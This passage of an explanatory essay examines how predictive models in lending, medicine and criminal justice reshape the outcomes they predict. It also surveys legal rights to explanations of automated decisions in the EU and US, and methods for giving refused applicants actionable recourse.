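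The model also assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a refusal might lower it, because the applicant then applies elsewhere and each new lender's credit check reduces the score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this effect but consider it small compared with that of a default. The more serious loss for the plasterer is probably the work that requires a van, and neither model includes it.

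### When the forecast changes the outcome

A bank can also accept an applicant but charge a higher interest rate because it expects a default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the higher payments then make a default more likely. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome.

In ordinary machine learning, the developer takes the data as fixed and looks for the model with the smallest average error. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They define the performative risk of a model as

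PR(*θ*) = 𝔼[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* is drawn from D(*θ*).

Here *θ* stands for the model's settings, *Z* for one person's characteristics and outcome, ℓ for the model's error on that person, and 𝔼 for the average. D(*θ*) is the population that results when people use that model to make decisions. Changing *θ* therefore changes both the predictions and the people they are about. When a bank retrains its model, it chooses the new settings *θ*ₜ₊₁ to minimise the average error on D(*θ*ₜ), the population that the previous model helped to produce.

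Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose established customers repay 70% of the time and new customers 30%, before the bank uses any forecasts. The bank then sets interest rates according to its forecasts, which moves each group's repayment rate from its original level further away from 50%, by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. Forecasts of 70% and 30% produce actual rates of 74% and 26%. The bank retrains and forecasts 74% and 26%, and the actual rates become 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, the rates approach 75% and 25%, where retraining would no longer change the forecasts.

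Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Its forecasts are exactly right on average, yet new customers default more often than they did before the bank started forecasting. An auditor who only compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong.

A stable model may not have the smallest possible error. In this example, the model with the smallest error would forecast about 83% and 17%, while the actual rates would be about 77% and 23%. Its forecasts are too extreme, but they make both groups' behaviour more predictable, which reduces the average squared error from 0.1875 to about 0.183. A developer judged only on predictive error would have a reason to prefer the model that makes new customers default most.

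Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the population. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A bank would have to find out from its customers how strongly its interest rates affect defaults, because the theorem does not provide this.

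### When fairer lending also costs the lender less

If loans change people's future scores, a policy that looks expensive on last year's data may turn out cheaper later. Valdrighi and colleagues examined this possibility in a second paper, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026). They imagined a lender that gives fairness a weight between 0 and 1 when choosing its cut-offs. Measured on the population before the policy changes it, a higher weight makes lending fairer but generally more expensive. They asked when a policy with a higher weight would be at least as good on both fairness and cost, and better on one, after each policy had changed the population.

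The main theorem uses a measure of fairness, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, that considers only the group bearing the greater burden. It also requires that a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point will, on average, cost the lender less in future if accepted than if refused. Under these conditions, the lender should never choose a fairness weight within a certain low range, which includes zero, because a higher weight would turn out better.

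With the earlier numbers, lending to an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying loses the bank only 0.05 on average today. That loss can be worth taking because an applicant who repays gains 75 points, and the bank can then lend to them at a profit. If the applicant defaults, the bank can refuse their next application.

An egalitarian measure, based on the gap between the groups, needs further conditions. A lender can narrow the gap by refusing more of the advantaged group, so the gain from the disadvantaged group must exceed the lender's loss on the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged one, because that would open a gap in the other direction.

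Valdrighi and colleagues then simulated 500,000 applicants using the same kind of US credit data as Liu and colleagues. The lender earned 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default. A default lowered the applicant's credit score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. With the Rawlsian measure, fairness weights below about 0.09 were poor choices when a repayment added 37.5 points to the score. This limit rose to 0.19 when a repayment added 75 points and to 0.27 when it added 150. In the 75-point case, raising the weight to 0.19 lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and did not change the cut-off for white applicants. With the egalitarian measure, the lender did best by ignoring fairness, because it lost more by refusing white applicants, who were the majority, than it gained from Black applicants.

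A lender's decisions can become more accurate while its applicants become worse off. In an extreme version of the simulation, repaying a loan added nothing to a borrower's score, but defaulting still removed 150 points. As the lender gave fairness more weight, it accepted more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy improved because, once those borrowers had defaulted and lost points, it could refuse them the next time and count the refusals as correct. When Valdrighi and colleagues measured the lender's gains and losses on loans instead of its accuracy, the improvement disappeared.

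A small increase in lending helps applicants too only if the lender's break-even chance of repayment is above the chance at which a loan starts to raise scores on average. If repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, that chance is two-thirds. The theorem and the simulation both cover a single round of decisions, and nobody followed real borrowers. The policies also set different cut-offs for Black and white applicants, which may be illegal in lending.

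### Accurate predictions about untreated patients

People sometimes predict an outcome so that they can change it. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a doctor may predict an illness in order to prevent it. But doctors also use predictions to decide whom not to treat when a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects.

Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die. Of these, 40 would survive with treatment and only 10 without it. If the hospital treats them all, 60 die and the model's measured accuracy is 60%. If the hospital trusts the model and withholds treatment, 30 more patients die, which raises the measured accuracy to 90%.

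In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem about this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. The theorem concerns discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who have an outcome from those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

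The example could also include another 100 patients whom the model predicts will survive. The hospital treats them in either case, and 70 survive. The AUC is about 0.65 when the hospital treats everyone, and rises to about 0.81 when it stops treating the first group. Anyone monitoring the model by AUC would conclude that it was working better.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe how this might happen with radiotherapy at the end of life. A hospital wants to spare cancer patients needless side effects, so it gives the treatment only to those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, and the model predicts this correctly. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would have benefited most.

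The example is hypothetical, but some doctors do use predictions this way. For instance, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to help doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The theorem covers a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the new model divides patients into two groups. In numerical experiments, the harm occurred even without unusually large treatment effects. Neither the theorem nor the experiments show how often the harm occurs in hospitals.

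A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose nobody received a preventive drug until a model identified patients at high risk of a heart attack, and the drug then prevented many of those attacks. The flagged patients' rate of heart attacks would move closer to everyone else's, and the model's AUC would fall. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it while it was preventing heart attacks. In this simple setting, the hospital can interpret a change in the AUC only if it knows whether it previously treated everyone or no one, and whether it now treats the patients with the best predicted outcomes or those with the worst.

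Calibration is the match between predicted and observed rates. If the model originally gave each of the 100 patients a 40% chance of survival and only 10 survive without treatment, its prediction is now 30 percentage points too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have improved any treatment decision. Doctors either treated the same people as before or changed the treatment only where it made no difference.

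Retraining is the usual response to poor calibration, but here it could make matters worse. A new model fitted to the untreated patients would estimate their chance of survival at 10%, and the hospital would have even more reason not to treat them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case involving venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital refuses it to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may then worsen because they no longer get the treatment. If the technology improves, the hospital will not discover that it could now save them.

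The same could happen to the 84-year-old whose insurer stopped paying after the predicted seventeen days. If the family cannot afford further care and takes the patient home, the record will show a seventeen-day stay. A supplier that later used this record to test or retrain the model would count the prediction as correct.

### Convictions and jobs after pretrial detention

Courts provide better evidence of how decisions affect people afterwards, although this evidence concerns detention itself, not the software that may have influenced it. Simply comparing detained and released defendants would be misleading, because judges detain people they think are more dangerous or less likely to return to court. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang avoided this problem in their 2018 study *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*. They used court and tax records from Philadelphia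 and Miami-Dade County, where chance largely determines which judge handles a defendant's bail. Some judges are stricter than others, so similar defendants can be detained or released depending on who was on duty.

They found that release soon after the bail hearing lowered the chance of a conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer defendants pleaded guilty. People in jail may accept a plea deal to go home, even if they have a reasonable defence. Release also raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about 9 points. It had no clear net effect on crime, because detention prevented some offences before trial but led to more afterwards. Leslie and Pope's 2017 study of New York City used the same method and also found that detention increased convictions through guilty pleas.

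This is field evidence of cause and effect, which none of the lending or medical models above provide. It applies most directly to defendants about whom judges disagree, and is less informative about those nearly every judge would detain or release.

Detaining the defendant awaiting trial for theft could therefore affect the next risk score as well as the present case. A guilty plea adds a conviction to the criminal record, which the software uses, and a questionnaire that asks about employment may also record the lost job. The next judge sees a higher score with no sign that the earlier detention helped to raise it. The court also does not learn whether the defendant would have appeared at the hearing if released.

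This gap also makes new software hard to test. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the test data comes from the same decisions the software is supposed to improve. If a new tool recommends releasing people whom judges have always detained, the existing records cannot show directly whether it is right.

### What it costs to find out

The most direct remedy for selective labels is exploration, which means accepting some people the model would refuse, preferably chosen at random, and observing the outcomes. Suppose the bank lends to 100 of the self-employed tradespeople to whom its model gives a 60% chance of repaying. A hundred loans are easily enough to tell a 60% repayment rate from a 90% one. If the estimate is right, the bank can expect to lose about 100 units, and about 40 borrowers will default and lose 150 credit-score points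 each. If the true rate is 90%, the bank can expect to earn about 50 units and will discover a group of good customers.

In lending, a small experiment of this kind seems worthwhile, provided that the bank can bear the losses and does not pursue defaulting borrowers too harshly. Experimenting with court decisions is much harder to justify. Valdrighi and colleagues cite deciding bail by coin flip as an example of exploration that raises ethical concerns. Releasing defendants at random puts other people at risk, and detaining them at random would be worse.

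Researchers can sometimes learn from existing disagreements between decision-makers, as the bail studies did. This costs less than randomising decisions, but it works only as long as decision-makers differ. If every judge followed the same risk score, there would be no lenient judges to learn from. Outcome homogenisation causes a similar loss in lending, since the plasterer can build a repayment record only if some lender approves a loan.

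Tracking people for longer after a decision makes it possible to address its delayed effects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, an algorithm that uses records of what happened to people after earlier decisions, such as their savings two years after a loan application. ELF estimates how people would have fared under a new model and limits the probability of choosing one that breaks a fairness requirement set by the user. It returns no model if the evidence is too weak.

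The guarantee is a theorem, and it requires more than waiting for data. The earlier model must have had some chance of making each decision that the new one would make, so a bank that always refused applicants like the plasterer would still need to explore by approving some of them. Conditions must also stay the same while the bank collects its data, which becomes less likely the longer it waits. And the bank has to obtain financial information from people it turned away two years earlier, who have little reason to provide it.

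Simulation costs less and can begin before anyone uses the system. With FairSense, developers describe how decisions might affect people, simulate many possible futures and see which assumptions matter most for fairness. Yining She and colleagues applied it to lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing. They do not expect the descriptions to be perfect, since the aim is to find out what to monitor. If a simulation shows that fairness depends heavily on how refusals affect credit scores, the bank has a reason to measure that effect, which the simulation only assumes.

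For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial. Researchers choose at random which clinicians can use the model, then compare deaths and recoveries between the two groups' patients. Because they measure these outcomes instead of correct predictions, a model gets no credit for making its own forecasts come true. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is easier, but other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time. A trial takes time and money, and a harmful model will harm some patients during it. Without a trial, a harmful model can affect every patient, and the hospital may take the model's rising accuracy as a sign of success.

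## What affected people are told after a decision

When a bank refuses a plasterer a loan for a van, it has the plasterer's score, the application and the cut-off it applied, while the plasterer has only a letter. In the European Union, the plasterer could ask the credit bureau how it worked out the score, but only if the score largely decided the application. In the United States, the plasterer could get the bank's main reasons, but the bank would not have to explain how each one counted against the application. A defendant in Wisconsin may see a risk score with a warning that its formula is secret. A patient with a Medicare Advantage plan may never learn that the insurer used software.

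### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy. If the organisation makes decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also requires it to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the consequences it expects for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without waiting for a request. An organisation normally has a month to answer a request under Article 15.

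Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

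These definitions seem to let both companies in the plasterer's case avoid the rules on automated decisions. The bank can say that the processing was not solely automated because a loan officer handled the application, and the bureau can say that it supplied a number but made no decision. The German bureau SCHUFA made the second argument in a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts.

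In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

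The CJEU held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the remaining condition, a significant effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

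The main argument for this reading was that nobody would otherwise have to explain the score. The bank would be the only decision-maker, but it generally does not know how the bureau calculates scores. The bureau knows, but it would owe no explanation because it only supplied information. The CJEU wanted to close this gap, and the argument is persuasive, but the ruling makes the bureau's duties depend on how its customers use the score. A score of 580 may be a decision when the bureau sends it to a bank with a strict cut-off, but only one piece of evidence when it goes to a lender that also studies six months of bank statements. Applicants usually cannot tell which kind of lender they applied to.

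### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had, but lost in 2019.

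CK then had to get the judgment against Dun & Bradstreet enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it thought the company had told CK enough, although the company had provided nothing further since losing. CK went to court again. The information CK had received indicated very good credit standing, even though CK had been judged unable to afford €10 a month in the actual check.

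The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. For example, CK would learn whether the formula treated a 30-year-old and a 34-year-old alike. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

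In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard.

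The expert and the CJEU addressed somewhat different problems. CK could have used the formula, the values and the intervals to recalculate the score, probably with help, but few people could understand them unaided. A plain summary is far more useful to most people, but errors in it are more likely to go unnoticed. The phrase "actually applied" at least means that a company cannot satisfy Article 15 with a general description that does not match what its software did. That requirement does not ensure that a person can use the explanation to prove a mistake.

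The CJEU also limited what companies can withhold. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the CJEU found that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

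### Four rulings on SCHUFA

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, decided the four lawsuits brought by people who had received SCHUFA's lists of their scores in 2023. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* ("Information about the SCHUFA score"; Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of the lists, which rated each type of data on a scale from "++" down to a minus sign. When the same bank made several enquiries, SCHUFA put the claimant's chance of meeting the obligation at between 2.13% and 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the differences.

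The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to reveal the weights of the criteria that most affected the scores and to explain how much a lender could learn from each score. It had not required SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed in all four cases. According to Rijo, the Federal Court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing, which will also decide who pays for the appeals. None of the claimants has therefore won a fuller explanation yet.

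The Federal Court held that a person has a right to an explanation only if a company relied decisively on the score in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had really affected the claimants. The Dresden court must now examine whether a company relied decisively on each score. The claimants also have to reword two of their requests, because the judges found "most strongly" and the German word for a score's informative value too vague.

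The Federal Court's reasoning favours claimants much more than the result does. The court recognised that refused customers cannot see how a bank reached its decision, so it made their case easier to prove. As Pfitzer explains, the customer needs to show that the bureau sent a score to the company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive, and the bureau has to produce evidence against this. If SCHUFA sent the plasterer's score on Monday and the bank refused the loan on Wednesday, SCHUFA might try to show that the bank refused because of a missing tax return. It could not simply point out that German law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty is little evidence of how much weight they give the score in practice.

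Six higher regional courts, including those in Berlin, Munich and Stuttgart, had demanded more proof, which customers would have found difficult to provide. An Austrian decision of June 2026, published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), concerns a mail-order company that could get ratings of customers who wanted to pay by instalments or on invoice. The rating could come from a bureau in the company's own corporate group or from an outside one, and a poor result could lead to an automatic refusal. A customer who saw only the refusal would not know which bureau to ask.

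SCHUFA's letters of 2023 did not explain enough if a score was decisive. The Federal Court held that SCHUFA must say how it rates each type of data and how much weight it gives each type. It must also explain obvious anomalies, such as very different scores for the same person. The court rejected SCHUFA's general objection that this would reveal a trade secret. It followed the CJEU's view that a court or authority must weigh any real secret against the person's interest in an explanation. SCHUFA can still argue that a particular detail deserves protection, but it cannot refuse the whole explanation on this ground.

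In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) welcomes the easier proof. Hubrig writes that for years banks blamed SCHUFA for refusals and SCHUFA sent people back to the banks. But Hubrig objects that people must now lose a loan or a flat before they can learn how the score works, which turns a right to control one's own data into a means of limiting damage.

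The criticism is fair, because someone who plans to look for a flat in spring would gain most from an explanation in winter. The wording of Article 15 would also have allowed a wider duty, since it requires information about the logic "at least" in cases of automated decision-making. People can still get a copy of their data before they apply for anything, which lets them spot a stranger's missed payments in their file but does not show them why an accurate file produces a low score. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it provides only for people's own information and never sends to companies. If Dresden accepts this, SCHUFA will not have to explain the one score that people can consult without applying for anything.

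The Federal Court also found no right under the GDPR to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. The plasterer could therefore learn how heavily the bureau weighed a short credit history, but not whether anyone had tested the model on self-employed people. According to Pfitzer, a new scoring provision in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, section 37a, which took effect on 20 November 2026, responds to this gap. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of giving bureaus legal certainty, but complained in February that the draft would not achieve it. It particularly criticised the draft's absolute ban on using address data.

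### Lenders' duties and the AI Act

The German provision belongs to a law implementing the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a lender that rejects a consumer's credit application must tell the consumer without delay. If the lender used automated processing to assess creditworthiness, it must also disclose this and explain how to obtain a human assessment and contest the decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal.

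These rights apply when an assessment involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the result. They also make the lender the obvious place for the consumer to ask. The lender may still know little about how a bureau calculated the score, a problem that concerned the CJEU in OQ's case. To comply, the lender will probably have to obtain better information from the bureau, and the consumer may also need to use the GDPR against the bureau.

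The directive protects people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or profession, so the plasterer would have these rights when borrowing for a new kitchen but not for the work van. The GDPR has no such restriction, because it covers data about any living person.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems the act lists as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide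 the same right.

People are unlikely to ask for this explanation unless they know that the deployer used a high-risk system. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. That duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, along with most of the other rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone the rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as some medical devices.

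Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act from the postponed duties, so its starting date remained August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the postponed rules, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027. Even if they can, many people will not know there is anything to ask about.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

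American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, normally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. These rules also cover business loans, so a plasterer who was refused a loan for a van could get the bank's reasons.

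A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a report from a credit bureau. The lender must disclose the score it used and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. It must also name the bureau and tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. The notice must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. If the notice listed "delinquency on accounts", the plasterer, who had never missed a payment, would know that something was wrong and whom to contact.

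The reasons can be very brief, however. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. The European explanation should be fuller, since a credit bureau has to describe how it rated and weighed the data, but an American applicant, unlike a European one, does not first have to show that a score was decisive.

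Learned models make even a short list of reasons harder to produce. When a model has hundreds of inputs that affect one another, different methods of ranking them may select different reasons for the same refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, said in 2022 that a lender is not excused from giving reasons because its model is too complicated to explain. In 2023 it said that lenders may not pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it does not reflect the real one. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general retreat from guidance, but lenders must still give specific reasons because the statute and Regulation B require them.

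Outside lending, federal law has no general requirement to tell people that software influenced a decision about them. A 2024 Colorado law would have required deployers to notify people before using a high-risk system in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care, and to give them the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 Colorado's AI legislation has not yet required any notices. The replacement will still require notice, and it will give deployers 30 days after an unfavourable decision to describe in plain language what they decided and what part the software played.

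### Secret formulas in court and missing notices in medicine

A defendant can learn that a court used a score and still not find out how it worked. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep seeing COMPAS risk scores, with warnings. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked the car to a shooting. The presentence report included bar charts that rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS refused to reveal how the tool weighed its factors because it considered the method a trade secret.

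Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records used to produce the score. It also stressed that the score had not determined the sentence and that other factors supported it. The court required warnings about the tool's limitations, including the secrecy of its method and evidence that it might overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

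Checking the inputs would help a defendant whose record contains someone else's conviction, but not one whose answers are correct and who suspects that the formula gives too much weight to, say, a parent's criminal record. The warning goes to the judge, who cannot examine the formula either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked, and she would have let the company file a brief to help explain it. A warning may make a careful judge more sceptical, but the judge cannot tell from it whether a particular score is too high, or by how much.

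The 84-year-old patient in the nursing facility gets a different kind of notice. If the insurer runs a Medicare Advantage plan, the facility must give the patient a standard form at least two days before the insurer stops paying. The form gives the date coverage ends and explains how to appeal. If the patient appeals, the insurer must provide a second form that explains the decision in more detail, with the facts of the case and the coverage rules it applied. The insurer doesn't have to disclose on either form that a model predicted a stay of seventeen days.

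When an insurer stops paying for a patient's care, the family may need to question the software's prediction of how long the patient would need it. In 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use software to help make such predictions, but that they cannot end care on the basis of the prediction alone and must consider the individual patient's condition. A family given only a medical explanation has no particular reason to suspect that the insurer broke this rule. If the family knew that the software had predicted seventeen days of care, it could ask why payment had stopped on the eighteenth day and whether anyone had looked at the patient's latest progress.

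### Explanations that discourage appeals

People generally react well to explanations. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one.

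The explanations also made people less inclined to appeal. Average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when the process was explained and 4.33 when the outcome was explained. The researchers attributed much of the gain in trust to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, sees this as a reason for courts to explain their use of AI, because explanations help people feel that the court takes their concerns seriously.

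Older experiments suggest that the style of an explanation may matter less than whether there is one. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people invented automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. Each explanation listed how much each factor had counted, said which changes would have produced a different result, described a similar person from the past, or gave statistics about people in the same categories. The style affected people's judgements of fairness mainly when they could compare several styles. When they saw only one, the kind of decision mattered more. A refused borrower normally gets one letter, so a bank might gain little goodwill by improving its explanations, although a better explanation could still be far more useful.

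An explanation may not need to contain information to win trust. In a small 2019 laboratory study, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had thirty people use a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. A small study of food recommendations is weak evidence about courts, but the result fits the Dublin finding that much of the benefit comes from feeling respected. A court could convey respect with a courteous paragraph that told the defendant nothing about the score.

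Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a bank turns down 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 300 appeal, including 30 of those wrongly refused. The bank then starts sending explanations, and appeals fall to 150. If the letters are specific, people who were rightly refused may see no point in appealing, while others notice a stranger's debt in their file. The 150 appeals might then include 60 from wrongly refused applicants, twice as many as before. If the letters are merely reassuring, everyone may become half as likely to appeal, and only 15 of the wrongly refused applicants would. The bank would see the same fall in appeals in both cases.

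The Dublin study measured what people thought they would do after an imaginary ruling, so it cannot distinguish these two possibilities. Real defendants also have much more to lose. A more informative experiment would put mistakes into some decisions and compare how often people appealed against the right and wrong ones. Until someone does this with the letters that banks and insurers send, a fall in appeals is poor evidence that an explanation works, particularly since the organisation that writes it saves money when people don't appeal.

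## Advice on getting a different decision next time

An applicant who is refused a loan may care less about the bank's reasons than about recourse, a way to get the loan next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument that recourse matters because people can plan their lives only if society is organised in a regular and understandable way. Advice on recourse must still be true when the applicant reapplies, whereas an explanation only has to be true of the original refusal.

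### The cheapest change that works

Suppose the bank calculates its own score by subtracting twice an applicant's debts from their annual income, both in thousands. It lends to anyone who scores at least 20. The plasterer earns 30 and owes 8, so the score is 30 − 2 × 8 = 14. The bank refuses the loan and advises the plasterer to repay 3, which would bring the score to 30 − 2 × 5 = 20.

Such advice usually comes from a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the facts would have to differ for the decision to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these explanations to anyone affected by an automated decision. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. The lender doesn't have to reveal how its model works. Its software looks for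 an altered version of the applicant, *x*′, that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the score of the altered version, and *y*′ is the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real data. The software raises *λ* until the score is close enough to the target.

The result depends on how the lender measures the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical distance from the median and adding up the results. If applicants' incomes typically lie 10 from the median and their debts 2, earning 6 more is a distance of 0.6 and repaying 3 is a distance of 1.5. Earning 6 more is then the closest change, but the plasterer is unlikely to manage it without a van.

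The smallest change that would alter a decision may also be impossible to make. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then looked for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. For the two black students, those changes included being white. This is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the model's predictions depended on race.

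Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limited the search to things a person can do. They look for the action *a* that solves this problem:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*).

The condition *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 means that the model approves the applicant after the action. *A*(*x*) is the set of feasible actions, which excludes becoming younger or losing a degree, and the cost measures how hard an action is. If the plasterer changes income by *a*₁ and debts by *a*₂, approval requires *a*₁ − 2*a*₂ ≥ 6. With income fixed, the easiest solution is *a*₂ = −3, and if the plasterer could repay only 2, the method would prove that no solution exists.

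Ustun and colleagues used the method to check how difficult credit models made it for people to win approval. They measured difficulty by how many percentiles a person had to move on some feature. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, they strengthened a penalty that makes a model use fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but the median difficulty rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost every route to approval. The obstacle was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, which a lender could replace with one that recorded only recent defaults. In another dataset, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median difficulty for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66.

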